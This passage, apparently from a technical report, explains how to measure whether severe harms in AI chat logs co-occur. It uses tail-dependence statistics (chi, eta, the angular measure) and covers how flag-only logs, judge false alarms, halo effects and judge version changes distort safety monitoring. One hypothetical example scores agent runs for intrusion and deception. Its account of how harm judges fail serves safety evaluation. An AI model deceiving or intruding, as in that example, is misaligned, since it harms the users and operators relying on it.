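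Companies have good reasons, such as cost and privacy, to keep only the conversations that a classifier has flagged. This can make independent harms look negatively correlated. The table shows an invented log of a million conversations in which harms A and B occur independently, each in 1% of conversations.

| | Severe in B | Not severe in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe in A** | 100 | 9,900 |
| **Not severe in A** | 9,900 | 980,100 |

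In the whole log, the correlation between the two labels is zero. Now the company deletes the 980,100 conversations without a flag. In the remaining file, 1% of the conversations with A also have B, but all those without A have B, because otherwise they wouldn't be in the file. The correlation is now −0.99. This is Berkson's paradox, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described for hospital patients.

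Two harms can be strongly dependent and still be negatively correlated in the flagged file. If both are equally common and a share c of the conversations with one also has the other, their correlation in that file is −(1 − c), which is never positive. When c is 50%, the correlation is −0.5.

The file still contains the right conditional share, 100 out of 10,000, because no severe cases were deleted. It lacks the baseline for comparison, but the company can recover that by keeping just the total count of conversations before deletion.

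A clearly negative correlation between rare harms is a good warning sign that somebody has removed harmless conversations from the log. In a complete log, two harms that each occur in 1% of conversations have a correlation of only −0.01 even if they never occur together.

#### Screens and safeguards

Some systems check the model's answer for harm only if the user's message looked suspicious. In Hu and colleagues' data, this would miss 32 of the 141 harmful answers, because they followed prompts that annotators had rated as safe. The loss may be small for severe harms, since 29 of the 32 answers were at the lowest harmful level and none were at the highest. But only seven answers in the whole dataset reached the highest level, so this is weak evidence about catastrophic failures.

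Safeguards can also hide joint extremes. If a product ends the conversation at the first severe sign of self-harm, a delusion that would have come up ten messages later never enters the log. The two harms then look less related than they are, especially in the cases the safeguard catches most reliably, which are probably the worst ones. Following the same users into their next conversations would recover some of the missing data.

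### False alarms and shared mistakes

Independent false alarms can make related harms look much less related than they are. Suppose a log has ten million conversations, of which 1,000 (1 in 10,000) are severe for self-harm and 1,000 are severe for delusion. If 500 of these are severe for both, half of the severe self-harm conversations are also severe for delusion. A judge flags every severe case, but in each category it also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other conversations, independently of the other category. It then flags about 11,000 conversations for self-harm, and about 511 of those for delusion too. The measured share is just under 5%, compared with a true share of 50%.

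About 500 of the 511 joint extremes are real, compared with one in eleven of the self-harm flags. The team can therefore correct the estimate by checking a random sample of the single flags by hand, estimating from it how many of all the single flags are real, and dividing the number of real joint extremes by that total.

A false alarm rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. Hu and colleagues compared a GPT-5 grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions about model answers, of which 146 were harmful. The grader found 70 of these and also flagged 233 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 4.8%. If one conversation in 10,000 in a log is harmful, about one in a thousand of this grader's flags would be correct. A cutoff at the highest severity level should produce fewer false alarms, since these figures count any level of harm.

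Missed cases also reduce the measured share. Ji and colleagues trained a model to detect harm at three levels of severity, and it found 64% of the severe cases. If two categories both had this detection rate, with independent misses and no false alarms, a true share of 50% would be measured as 32%.

Human labels are a better standard but far from perfect. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators relabeled prompts from an existing safety dataset, and 27.5% of the prompts changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse. When these annotators disagreed with each other on a four-point scale, they were mostly one level apart. This means there were few disputes about whether a prompt was safe or harmful, but it is less reassuring for joint extremes, because the threshold usually lies between the two highest levels, where a one-level difference decides whether a case counts.

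#### When one mistake raises several scores

Errors that affect several categories at once have the opposite effect. Suppose self-harm and delusion are unrelated, with the same rates of severe cases and false alarms as before, but half of the false alarms flag both categories. About 5,000 of the 11,000 conversations with a self-harm flag then also have a delusion flag, which gives a measured share of 45% when the true share is 0.01%.

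Hu and colleagues report that 143 of their grader's 233 false alarms came from harmless answers that mentioned something close to a harm, such as crisis support or a refusal. An answer that lists helplines for suicide and for domestic violence could set off false alarms in both categories.

When people rate others on several qualities, a general impression influences every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. Model judges show something similar. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers, and found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria that the judges were supposed to assess separately. Some of that correlation may be real, since a good answer is often good in several ways.

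Sunkavalli tried to separate the real correlation between scores from the halo effect. He first used a statistical model to estimate how good each essay was and how harsh each judge was, then correlated what was left of the scores on five skills. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the twelve judges. Trained human raters did no better when they and the models scored the same essays on the same traits. A human reviewer who scores every harm in a conversation is therefore not a safe check on the model judge. It would be better to have different people review different categories.

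The same precaution helps with models. When the judges scored each skill in a separate call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for its main results, although they cost more. Using a different model for each category may not remove the remaining halo, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a judge tends to accept another model's wrong answer when the judge would have given the same answer.

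These correlations come from ordinary essays and chat answers, not severe harm, so the modest halo they show could be weaker or much stronger among the worst conversations. A company could measure the halo there directly by taking conversations that score high for both self-harm and delusion, deleting the passages about self-harm, and scoring delusion again. If the delusion score drops even though every delusional passage remains, the self-harm passages had raised the judge's original score.

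### Pooling topics and periods

As with the coding conversations in the Claude study, combining topics can create dependence between harms that doesn't exist within any single topic, even if the scores are perfect. Suppose 100,000 of ten million conversations are about personal crises. Of these, 1,000 are severe for self-harm, 1,000 for delusion and 10 for both, as independence predicts. Among the other 9.9 million, 99 are severe for each harm and practically none for both. The whole log then has 1,099 severe cases of each harm. An analyst who ignored the topics would expect 0.12 joint extremes if the harms were independent, but would find 10, over 80 times as many.

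Changes in harm rates over time can also make unrelated harms appear dependent. If two unrelated harms are both ten times as frequent in one month as in the rest of the year, joint extremes over the whole year are about three times as common as expected under independence.

The change may also be in the judge. Sunkavalli's average score for the same essays was 133 points lower, out of 1,000, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 than with 4.5. Suppose a company updated its judge halfway through a log, and the new version gave much higher scores for every harm. All the exceedances would then come from the second half, which would double the number of joint extremes for unrelated harms. Scoring the whole log with one version avoids this. If that costs too much, the company can regularly rescore a fixed set of conversations. In Sunkavalli's tests, this method detected four of five version changes with only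 20 essays.

Whether pooling can also change the class of a pair depends on how the groups differ. If the number of topics is fixed and the harms are independent within each topic, chi remains 0. In that case chi(u) is at most 1/w times its value under independence, where w is the smallest topic's share of the log, so it still falls to 0 as the threshold rises.

This limit disappears if conditions vary without bound. Suppose that each day the scores for two harms are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, but the spread changes from day to day and is occasionally very large. For one standard choice of how it varies, the pooled scores follow a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom and zero correlation, which has a chi of about 0.08. The harms are then asymptotically dependent in the pooled log, although they are independent within each day. The most extreme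 scores come from the rare days with a very large spread, when both harms have a good chance of being extreme.

To measure how much of an overlap comes from topics and periods, the team should keep the same thresholds throughout, calculate the expected number of joint extremes for each topic in each month, and add up the results. In the example with personal crises, the total is 10, the same as the number observed, so the topic explains all of the overlap. The method only works for conditions that the log records in enough detail. If a faulty update made a model erratic for six hours, the harms would still look related in a breakdown by month, and only a breakdown by hour would show that the update was the reason.

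## Measuring how two harm categories behave together at their extremes

Once the log is prepared, a team can measure the tail dependence between two harm categories using only their ranks. The team estimates chi for each pair. If chi is 0, it also estimates eta, the coefficient of tail dependence, which describes how fast joint extremes become rare. The procedure below mostly follows Kiriliouk and colleagues, who apply it to stock prices.

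### Putting both scores on one scale

Ranks divided by the number of conversations are awkward for studying extremes, because the whole top thousandth lies between 0.999 and 1. Statisticians therefore stretch the top end. They list the conversations from worst to mildest in each category and calculate

X* = number of conversations / place in the list.

On the unit-Pareto scale, a conversation with a value of t is among the worst 1 in t for a harm category, so the probability of exceeding t is 1/t. In a log of a million conversations, the worst one for self-harm has a value of 1,000,000, the second worst 500,000 and the thousandth worst 1,000. In the notation used so far, X* = 1/(1 − U), so the threshold u = 0.999 becomes t = 1,000.

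The team then takes the smaller of each conversation's two values:

T = min(X*, Y*).

Suppose a conversation is the 50th worst for self-harm and the 400th worst for delusion. Its values are 20,000 and 2,500, so T is the smaller one, 2,500. This means the conversation is among the worst 1 in 2,500 in both categories, but is not a joint extreme at any stricter threshold. The team can therefore count the joint extremes at any threshold using only the T values, and can study those values with tools made for one variable.

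### Plotting chi(u)

The analysis starts with a plot of chi(u) against u. To estimate chi(u), the team counts the conversations that rank among the worst k in both categories and divides by k, the number of conversations above the threshold in each category. It repeats this for many values of k, starting with the worst tenth of the log and continuing until only a handful of conversations are extreme in both categories. The horizontal axis should run in powers of ten (worst tenth, worst hundredth and so on), because a linear axis would squeeze everything beyond the worst hundredth into a narrow strip at the edge.

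If the curve levels off above zero, the pair looks asymptotically dependent. But a curve that is on its way to zero can take so long to get there that the log runs out first. For a normal copula with a correlation of 0.6, whose chi is 0, the values are:

| Threshold | chi(u) |
|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 10 | 0.39 |
| Worst 1 in 100 | 0.19 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 0.095 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 0.049 |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 0.026 |
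| Worst 1 in a million | 0.014 |

Each time the threshold becomes ten times stricter, chi(u) falls by about half. A log of 100,000 conversations would have about 188 joint extremes at the worst hundredth, nine or ten at the worst thousandth, and almost none at stricter thresholds. The plot would end at around 0.1, and its last few points would be too scattered to show whether the curve was still falling or levelling off there. At a correlation of 0.8, chi(u) is still about 0.10 at the worst millionth.

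*Gaussian mixture copulas for flexible dependence modelling in the body and tails* (2025) shows that a mixture of normal distributions can have a chi(u) arbitrarily close to 1 at any chosen threshold u, even though chi, the limit of chi(u) as u approaches 1, is 0 for a single normal copula. A log that pools conversations about coding, homework and personal crises is also a mixture, so a high chi(u) at one threshold is weak evidence about chi.

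### The Ledford-Tawn model

In 1996 the statisticians Anthony Ledford and Jonathan Tawn proposed a model that covers both classes of tail dependence. If two categories are exactly independent, the probability that both exceed t is 1/t². If they are asymptotically dependent, it is roughly proportional to 1/t. The model allows for all the powers in between:

P(X* > t and Y* > t) = L(t) t^(−1/eta), with eta above 0 and at most 1.

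Making the threshold ten times stricter makes joint extremes about 10^(1/eta) times rarer. This factor is 10 when eta is 1, about 18 when eta is 0.8, and 100 when eta is 1/2, the value for exact independence. An eta below 1/2 means that severe cases of the two harms occur together less often than they would under independence. If eta were 0.4 and L were 1, a billion conversations would contain 0.1 joint extremes on average at a threshold of 1 in 10,000, compared with 10 under independence.

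#### The slowly varying factor

L(t) represents whatever the power of t does not capture. The model requires only that L is slowly varying, meaning that for any fixed positive number c, the ratio L(ct)/L(t) approaches 1 as t grows. Constants and logarithms both have this property. For example, when t doubles from one million to two million, its natural logarithm rises only from 13.8 to 14.5.

For the normal copula, *Quantile function expansion using regularly varying functions* (2017) gives L as a constant times a power of the logarithm of t. At a correlation of 0.6, eta is 0.8 and the exponent of the logarithm is −0.375. L falls from 0.69 at t = 10 to 0.49 at t = 10,000 and 0.43 at t = 1,000,000. From t = 10 to t = 1,000,000, L shrinks by a factor of 1.6, while t^(−1/eta) shrinks by a factor of 1.8 million.

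L has little effect on how fast joint extremes become rare, but it can have a large effect on how many there are. If two pairs have the same eta and one has an L ten times as large, it has ten times as many joint extremes at every threshold. Lescart, Kiriliouk and Naveau (2026), in *A sub-asymptotic model for bivariate threshold exceedances*, simulated three samples of 1,000 points, all with a chi of 0 and an eta of 0.9. The dependence among the extremes looks weak in one sample, moderate in another and strong in the third. They therefore recommend looking at the whole curve of chi(u). A safety team should do the same, because the limits alone would not show which of the three situations it was in.

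Multiplying the model's equation by t gives the link between the two measures:

chi(u) = L(t) t^(1 − 1/eta), where t = 1/(1 − u).

If eta is below 1, the power of t makes chi(u) fall to 0. If eta is 1, the power of t drops out and chi is the limit of L, which in principle can also be 0. For example, if L(t) is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of t, chi(u) is 0.11 at a tail probability of 1 in 10,000 and 0.07 at 1 in a million, and it keeps falling towards 0. Asymptotic dependence therefore requires an eta of 1 and an L whose limit is above 0.

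### Estimating eta

Under the model, T has a tail that falls off roughly like a power of t, and eta determines the power. Take the conversations where T exceeds some high threshold t₀. Because L hardly changes over a moderate range, it nearly cancels out of the conditional probability:

P(T > t₀ eˢ, given T > t₀) ≈ e^(−s/eta).

In other words, the logarithm of T/t₀ has approximately an exponential distribution with mean eta. The average of these logarithms is therefore an estimate of eta. This is the Hill estimator, named after the statistician Bruce Hill, who published it in 1975. With T₍₁₎ as the largest value, T₍₂₎ as the next and so on, the estimate from the m largest values is

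eta estimate = (1/m) × the sum of ln(T₍ᵢ₎ / T₍ₘ₊₁₎) for i = 1 to m.

Suppose the five largest values of T in a log of a million conversations are 12,500, 6,250, 4,000, 3,125 and 2,500. With m = 4, the team divides each of the first four by 2,500, which gives 5, 2.5, 1.6 and 1.25. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.61, 0.92, 0.47 and 0.22, which average 0.80. A real estimate needs far more than four values, and its uncertainty depends on how many joint extremes the log contains.

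The team also has to choose m. A small m makes the estimate noisy, and a large one includes conversations that are too mild for the power law to apply. The usual approach is to plot the estimate against m and look for a range where it stays roughly level. A small bias can remain even then. For the normal copula with a correlation of 0.6, the Hill estimate from values of T above 10,000 would average about 0.78, slightly below the true eta of 0.80, because L is still falling.

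#### The generalised Pareto fit

Another way to estimate eta is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for how far a variable exceeds a high threshold. It has a shape ξ and a scale σ, and the probability that the excess T − t₀ is greater than z is

(1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Under the Ledford-Tawn model, the shape parameter is eta. The team estimates eta by choosing the shape and scale that make the observed excesses most likely.

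The generalised Pareto estimate is less sensitive than the Hill estimate to a constant offset in the data. In *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks*, Holger Drees estimates how heavy the tail of American hospital charges is. The Hill estimate rose almost steadily as he included more than the 300 largest charges, so there was no level stretch to read it from. It became nearly flat after he added $300,000 to every charge. The generalised Pareto estimate is unaffected by such a shift and was stable from the start. However, fitting a second parameter makes it noisier, so a team with few joint extremes may prefer the Hill estimator. If the two estimates clearly disagree, the threshold is probably too low.

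#### A shortcut that can mislead

A team can also turn any single value of chi(u) into a rough value of eta:

eta(u) = log(1 − u) / (log(1 − u) + log chi(u)).

Lescart and colleagues warn that even at u = 0.9999 this number can make a pair look asymptotically independent when it isn't. Suppose chi(u) is 0.2 at every high threshold, so the true eta is 1. The formula gives 0.74 at the worst hundredth, 0.85 at 1 in 10,000 and only 0.90 at 1 in a million. The normal copula with a correlation of 0.6 is asymptotically independent, but the formula gives almost the same value for it at the worst hundredth, 0.73.

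The formula treats L as 1, so when L is 0.2 it gives an eta that is too low. The Hill estimator avoids this error because it uses ratios of T values, in which a constant L cancels out. For the pair with a constant chi(u) of 0.2, the Hill estimate would be close to 1 in a large log.

### Why chi and chi-bar go together

In 1999 Stuart Coles, Janet Heffernan and Jonathan Tawn put eta on a more familiar scale:

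chi-bar = 2 eta − 1.

Chi-bar is 0 under exact independence, 1 under asymptotic dependence, and negative when extremes occur together less often than they would under independence. For a normal copula, it equals the correlation. *Self-thresholding angular-radial models of extremal dependence* (2026) confirms this for its own model when the correlation is not negative. A chi-bar of 0.6 means joint extremes become rare at about the same rate as in a normal copula with a correlation of 0.6.

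Statisticians report chi and chi-bar together because each measures the strength of dependence in only one of the two classes. Chi is 0 for every asymptotically independent pair, and *Continuous mixtures of Gaussian processes as models for spatial extremes* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding chi-bar. But chi-bar is 1 for every asymptotically dependent pair, whether the severe cases coincide 1% of the time or 90%.

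The team would start with chi-bar. If it is clearly below 1, the limit chi is 0 and chi-bar describes the strength of the remaining dependence. If it could be 1, the level of chi(u) at the highest usable thresholds matters more. Often the team will not be able to tell from the log which case applies, and *Neural Bayes estimation and selection for complex bivariate extremal dependence models* (2025) warns that picking the wrong class can lead to incorrect extrapolations. The self-thresholding model can instead assign a probability to each class. Reporting "70% likely to be asymptotically dependent" would be more honest than reporting a single label, although the number would depend partly on the team's assumptions.

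An ordinary correlation over the whole log can be used as chi-bar only if the copula is normal, although it is much easier to compute. Drees advises against fitting one family of copulas to all the data, because the many moderate observations then determine what the model predicts for the extremes. In a chat log, the estimated risk of joint catastrophes would then depend mainly on ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or help with spreadsheets.

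### One billion conversations

Suppose a company has a log of one billion conversations and two harm categories. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, each category has 100,000 exceedances. The table shows the expected number of joint extremes for three copulas at three thresholds. In the last row, chi(u) is 0.2 at every threshold.

| Pair | chi | chi-bar | eta | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
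|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly independent | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Normal copula, correlation 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4,911 | 258 | 14 |
| Asymptotically dependent | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

The first two pairs are both asymptotically independent. At the 1 in 10,000 threshold, one has 10 joint extremes and the other has almost 500 times as many. At 1 in a million, the ratio is nearly 14,000. The 14 conversations in the last column are each among the worst 1,000 out of a billion in both categories. A team that took "asymptotically independent" to mean independent would expect only one such conversation in a thousand logs of this size.

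Classical methods for joint extremes rely only on the limit and have a similar weakness. *Modelling non-stationary extremal dependence through a geometric approach* (2025) notes that they perform poorly on asymptotically independent data.

Assuming that chi(u) stays constant causes an error in the other direction. Suppose the true copula is the normal one in the table, and the team measures chi(u) at the worst 1 in 100, where conversations are plentiful, and gets 0.19. If it assumes that this share also holds at 1 in a million, it will predict about 188 joint extremes when the true number is 14. Measuring at 1 in 10,000 lowers the prediction to 49, which is still more than three times the true number.

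Max-stable processes, which have been popular for modeling spatial extremes such as extreme weather, always assume asymptotic dependence except in the case of exact independence. According to *Modeling of spatial extremes in environmental data science* (2024), when the real dependence weakens towards the extremes, these models capture its average strength, so they slightly underestimate joint extremes at fairly low levels and may grossly overestimate them far beyond the data.

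For a safety team, overestimating is usually less dangerous than underestimating, since preparing for 188 cases also covers 14. But an overestimate can still do harm if the team has to choose which pair of categories to work on, because a pair with a high chi(u) at the worst hundredth may have fewer joint catastrophes than a pair whose chi(u) starts lower and falls more slowly. For example, a pair with a constant chi(u) of 0.05 has only about a quarter as many joint extremes as the normal pair at the worst hundredth, but at 1 in a million it has 50 and the normal pair has 14.

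Using eta gives a much better answer in this example. Starting from the 4,911 joint extremes at 1 in 10,000, with an eta of 0.8 and a constant L, the team predicts 15.5 at 1 in a million. This is close to the true value because L changes little between the two thresholds. In practice the team would have only an estimate of eta, and any error in it would affect the prediction more the further the prediction extended into the tail.

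### Insurance claims and bank shares

Intermediate values of eta also occur in real data. Drees analyses health insurance data in which each claimant has hospital charges and other charges, much as a conversation has separate scores for self-harm and delusion. He selected 1,959 claims from 1992 in which both kinds of charge were at least $25,000. The Hill estimate of eta was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.74.

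The interval excludes both 1/2 (exact independence) and 1 (asymptotic dependence). With an eta of 0.63, making both thresholds ten times stricter would make joint extremes about 39 times rarer. At the ends of the interval, the factor would be about 84 or 22, so the far tail remains very uncertain even with a fairly clear result. Earlier work on Danish fire insurance, which Drees also discusses, found the same pattern for damage to buildings and their contents.

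The estimate also depends on which claims are in the file. The original database contains only claims with total costs of at least $25,000, which creates an artificial negative dependence between the two charges. A log of only flagged conversations has the same problem. Drees avoided it by keeping only the claims in which both charges were high. When he also included claims in which only one charge was high, the estimate of eta rose.

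The added claims have this effect even though they are not joint extremes, because they change the ranks. A claim with very high hospital charges and low other charges moves every claim below it down one place in the hospital ranking, which changes the T values.

If a company keeps only the logged conversations that are severe in both categories, it loses those that are severe in only one, and the remaining ranks no longer show how extreme each conversation was in the full log. If it keeps every conversation that is severe in at least one category, the top ranks in each category stay the same. Deleting the harmless conversations then only divides every large T by the same number, which cancels out of the Hill estimate. So the company can still get a sound estimate of eta from flagged conversations, even though their ordinary correlations are badly distorted, as long as the flags catch all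 the severe cases in each category and it uses only T values above the cutoff for flagging.

Kiriliouk and colleagues studied weekly losses on three American shares between 2000 and 2013. Their estimates of eta suggest asymptotic dependence between the banks JP Morgan and Citibank. Dependence between JP Morgan and the technology company IBM was weaker. Banks are exposed to many of the same shocks, and two harm categories that respond to the same fault in a model might behave like the two banks. However, they caution that it is hard to draw conclusions from plots of these estimates by eye, and that formal tests may be a better guide.

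### When one harm predicts another but not the reverse

A team may also want to know whether severe cyber intrusion by an agent is a sign of severe deception, or the other way round. Chi(u) can't distinguish these because it is the same in both directions, and neither can eta, because T treats the two scores alike.

Garcin and Nicolas (2026), in *Directional Dependence of Extreme Events*, propose a measure that accounts for possible differences when the extremes don't coincide. They select the cases where one variable is extreme and average the other variable's rank, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two are unrelated, the average is 0.5. They then swap the variables, repeat the calculation and compare the two averages.

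In a hypothetical log of a million agent runs, 300 runs are among the worst 1,000 for both intrusion and deception. The other 700 severe intrusions also involve a good deal of deception, with deception ranks spread between 0.99 and 0.999, just below the threshold. The other 700 severe deceptions have intrusion ranks spread evenly over the rest of the log. Chi(0.999) is 0.3 in both directions, but the average deception rank of a severe intrusion is about 0.996, while the average intrusion rank of a severe deception is about 0.65. An auditor who finds an intrusion should always look for deception too, but most severe deceptions in this log are unrelated to intrusion.

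*Measuring Extreme Tail Association* (Das and Liu, 2026) uses unequal thresholds instead. Suppose the team takes the worst 1,000 cases in category B as its reference group. It then goes through the 1,000 worst cases in category A, starting with the very worst, and after each one records how many so far are also in the reference group. The measure squares these running counts, averages them and rescales the result so that it is 1 if both categories rank their worst cases identically. Swapping A and B can change the value.

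In one of their examples, chi is 2/3, but the measure is 0.44 in one direction and 0.74 in the other. In terms of a log, all of the worst 600 cases in B would be among the worst 1,000 in A, while only 400 of the worst 600 in A would be among the worst 1,000 in B. Anyone can make this comparison by counting, and for a safety team it may be easier to explain than the measure itself. (Das and Liu call their measure eta as well, but it has no direct connection to the coefficient of tail dependence.)

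They also applied it to daily returns of ten cryptocurrencies from 2021 to 2025. For large price rises, they found an asymmetric association between Bitcoin and several other currencies, including Litecoin and Dogecoin, which they interpret as Bitcoin having the greater influence. For large falls, they found little evidence of asymmetry in any of the nine pairs with Bitcoin.

The word "influence" overstates what the data show, because the returns in each pair come from the same day and don't show which price moved first. Garcin and Nicolas describe their own measure as a descriptive tool that doesn't establish causes, and the same caution applies here. Messages in a chat log are in order, so if severe delusion and severe self-harm often occur together, the team can check which appeared first. Even that wouldn't prove that one caused the other, because a crisis in the user's life could lead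 to both.

The directional measure that Das and Liu propose is 0 in both directions for asymptotically independent pairs (those with a chi of 0), however strong the dependence is at the thresholds a log can reach. They leave this case open and suggest the Ledford-Tawn coefficient as a possible starting point. The average rank that Garcin and Nicolas use is still informative for these pairs. For the normal copula with a correlation of 0.6, only 4.9% of the worst 1 in 10,000 cases in one category are also among the worst 1 in 10,000 in the other, but the average rank of all the worst cases from the first category is about 0.97 in the second. Most of the severe cases that don't count toward chi(u) are therefore still far worse in the second category than a typical conversation.

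## Finding which harms are extreme together with the angular measure

Chi and eta each reduce a pair of harm categories to a single number. A safety team may also want to know whether the worst conversations are about equally bad for self-harm and delusion or far worse for one of them. With ten categories instead of two, the team may also want to know which combinations of harms become extreme together. The angular measure describes both by giving the proportions of each harm in the worst conversations, but it works well only when the categories are asymptotically dependent.

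### Six conversations worked by hand

The construction, which again follows Kiriliouk and colleagues, starts from the unit-Pareto values (the number of conversations divided by each conversation's rank, with the worst ranked first). The team adds each conversation's values for the two categories. If the sum exceeds a high threshold, the team keeps the conversation and records the self-harm value as a share of the sum. The table shows six conversations from an invented log of 10,000, with the threshold at 1,000.

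| Conversation | Place, self-harm | Place, delusion | Value, self-harm | Value, delusion | Sum | Self-harm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 0.67 |
| B | 5 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 4 | 2,004 | 1.00 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 1,250 | 2,000 | 3,250 | 0.38 |
| D | 4,000 | 1 | 2.5 | 10,000 | 10,002.5 | 0.00 |
| E | 10 | 90 | 1,000 | 111 | 1,111 | 0.90 |
| F | 200 | 250 | 50 | 40 | 90 | not kept |

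F is balanced but too mild to count as extreme. Of the other five, A and C are joint extremes, while B and D are extreme in only one category.

E is harder to classify. Its share of 0.90 means it is nine times further down the list for delusion than for self-harm, but it is still in the worst 1% for delusion. A share near 0 or 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the second harm was mild.

A real analysis would use all the conversations above the threshold. There are about 20 in this log, because the probability of a sum above s is close to 2/s for large s, whatever the dependence. A histogram of their shares estimates the angular measure, which is the distribution that the shares approach as the threshold rises. Conversations that are extreme in both categories fall in the middle of the histogram, and those that are extreme in only one fall near the ends.

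For the American shares discussed earlier, Kiriliouk and colleagues kept the top 5% of 729 weeks, or about 36 weeks. The values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the two banks, JP Morgan and Citibank, but clustered near 0 and 1 for JP Morgan and IBM.

Chi can be calculated from the angular measure, as twice the average of the smaller of the two shares. It is 0 if all the mass is at the ends, 0.5 if the mass is spread evenly, and 1 if it is all at 0.5. The angular measure can't be calculated from chi, because pairs with the same chi can have different angular measures. For example, chi is 0.2 if a fifth of the mass is at exactly 0.5 and the rest is at the ends, in which case every joint extreme is equally severe for both harms. Chi is also 0.2 if two fifths of the mass is spread evenly and the rest is at the ends, but then many joint extremes are much worse for one harm than the other.

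The measure can also be lopsided. Suppose two thirds of the mass is at a self-harm share of 0.25 and one third is at 1. Every severe delusion comes with a self-harm value a third as large, so a conversation at the 1-in-3,000 level for delusion is at the 1-in-1,000 level for self-harm. But two thirds of the severe self-harm conversations have no comparable delusion. Chi doesn't show this asymmetry because it is 1/3 in both directions.

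### Any number of categories

With d categories, the team adds up all d values and divides each by the sum:

S = X₁* + … + X_d*, W = (X₁*/S, …, X_d*/S).

The angular measure H is the limiting distribution of W among conversations with S above a threshold, as the threshold rises. For three categories, the possible values of W form a triangle. Conversations near a corner are extreme in one harm, those near the middle of an edge in two, and those well inside the triangle in all three.

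H must satisfy the moment constraint that each category's average share is 1/d. This holds because the standardised values have the same distribution in every category, so no category can contribute more to the large sums than another. Any distribution of shares that meets the constraint is a valid angular measure. A few parameters cannot describe all of these distributions, so the estimators work directly with the observed shares.

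The constraint is this simple because S is a plain sum. Boulin and Bücher (2026), in *Dimension Reduction in Multivariate Extremes via Latent Linear Factor Models*, give the constraint for other ways of measuring size. With the Euclidean length and ten categories, for example, the average can range from 0.1 (no tail dependence) to 0.32 (perfect dependence). Two teams that measure size differently will get different angular measures from the same log.

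#### Plain and constrained estimates

The plain empirical estimator gives every kept conversation the same weight. Nothing forces it to meet the constraint, and in the example it doesn't: the five shares average 0.59 instead of 0.5. Two other estimators adjust the weights to bring the average to exactly 0.5 while keeping them as equal as possible. They differ in how they measure "equal". One maximises the sum of the logarithms of the weights and needs a numerical search. The other minimises the squared differences from equal weights, which gives a formula:

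weight of conversation i = (1/N) × [1 − (m − 1/2)(Wᵢ − m)/v],

where N is the number of kept conversations, and m and v are the mean and variance of their shares. In the example, D's weight rises from 20% to 28% and B's falls to 14%, because the sample had too much self-harm in it. The formula can produce negative weights, but rarely does in large samples.

Both constrained estimators are more precise than the plain one, and they are equivalent to each other in large samples. Kiriliouk and colleagues describe the effect of enforcing the constraint on the stock data as small but noticeable. The choice of threshold can matter far more than enforcing the constraint.

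### The blind spot

If all the categories are asymptotically independent, the limiting angular measure has all its mass at the corners, 1/d at each. For two categories, half is at 0 and half at 1. Exactly independent harms have this angular measure, and so do harms with a normal copula and a correlation of 0.9. *Multivariate Regular Variation on Cones* (2007) gives another example, in which one value is 1/U and the other is 1/(1 − U) for the same random number U between 0 and 1. The angular measure is the same even though one harm is at its worst exactly when the other is at its mildest.

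A team that used this limit to estimate the probability of a joint catastrophe would get zero in all three cases. According to *Hidden Regular Variation under Full and Strong Asymptotic Dependence* (2016), asymptotic independence "causes analysts to miss risk contagion" in this way. The paper also describes the opposite error. If two harms are so strongly dependent that all the mass is at one point in the middle, the limit assigns zero probability to cases where one harm is far worse than the other, even though such cases can occur.

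Estimates from real data use a finite threshold, which creates a different problem. The table shows how often the share would lie between 0.1 and 0.9 in a log of ten million conversations under exact independence and under a normal copula with a correlation of 0.9.

| Sum above | Conversations kept | Share in the middle, independent | Share in the middle, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 20,000 | 0.7% | 77% |
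| 10,000 | about 2,000 | 0.07% | 64% |
| 100,000 | about 200 | 0.007% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 | 0.0007% | 45% |

Both columns eventually fall to zero, but most analysts would read a histogram with 77% of its mass in the middle as strong asymptotic dependence. The pair described earlier with a fifth of its mass at 0.5 is asymptotically dependent, yet its histogram would look much less dependent at every threshold in the table.

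A steady fall in the middle mass as the threshold rises is a sign of asymptotic independence, so it helps to repeat the estimate at several thresholds. But with only 20 conversations left at the highest threshold, a fall from 54% to 45% could easily be due to chance.

In *Classification of Extremal Dependence in Financial Markets via Bootstrap Inference*, Hui, Resnick and Wang (2025) also consider histograms too sensitive to the threshold to classify a pair. They use a formal test that sorts pairs into four types by whether the angular measure covers only the two ends, the whole range, a narrower interval or a single point. When they ran it on 66 American and Chinese stocks, they found a lack of asymptotic independence within and between the two countries.

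The test probably couldn't have distinguished a pair of strongly correlated normal variables from an asymptotically dependent pair. Each stock had 822 observations, and each random resample in the test contained about 50, of which the ten or so largest counted as extreme. In the top fifth of the data, strongly correlated normal variables also have most of their mass in the middle. A team that ran the test on a chat log would need much higher thresholds.

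### Hidden regular variation

The angular measure depends on how common joint extremes are relative to single ones. If eta is below 1, that ratio falls to zero as the threshold rises, so joint extremes vanish from the limit even if a large log contains thousands of them.

In 2002 the probabilist Sidney Resnick proposed a way to recover them, called hidden regular variation. Maulik and Resnick (2006), in *Characterizations and examples of hidden regular variation*, developed the theory further. ("Regular variation" means that probabilities in the tail fall roughly as a power of the threshold.) The idea is to remove the axes, which is where conversations with only one extreme harm end up in the limit, and to study what remains on its own scale. Formally, let Z be the pair of standardised values. As t grows,

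t × P(Z/t is in A) → ν(A) for regions A away from the origin,

t × P(Z/b(t) is in A) → ν₀(A) for regions A away from the axes,

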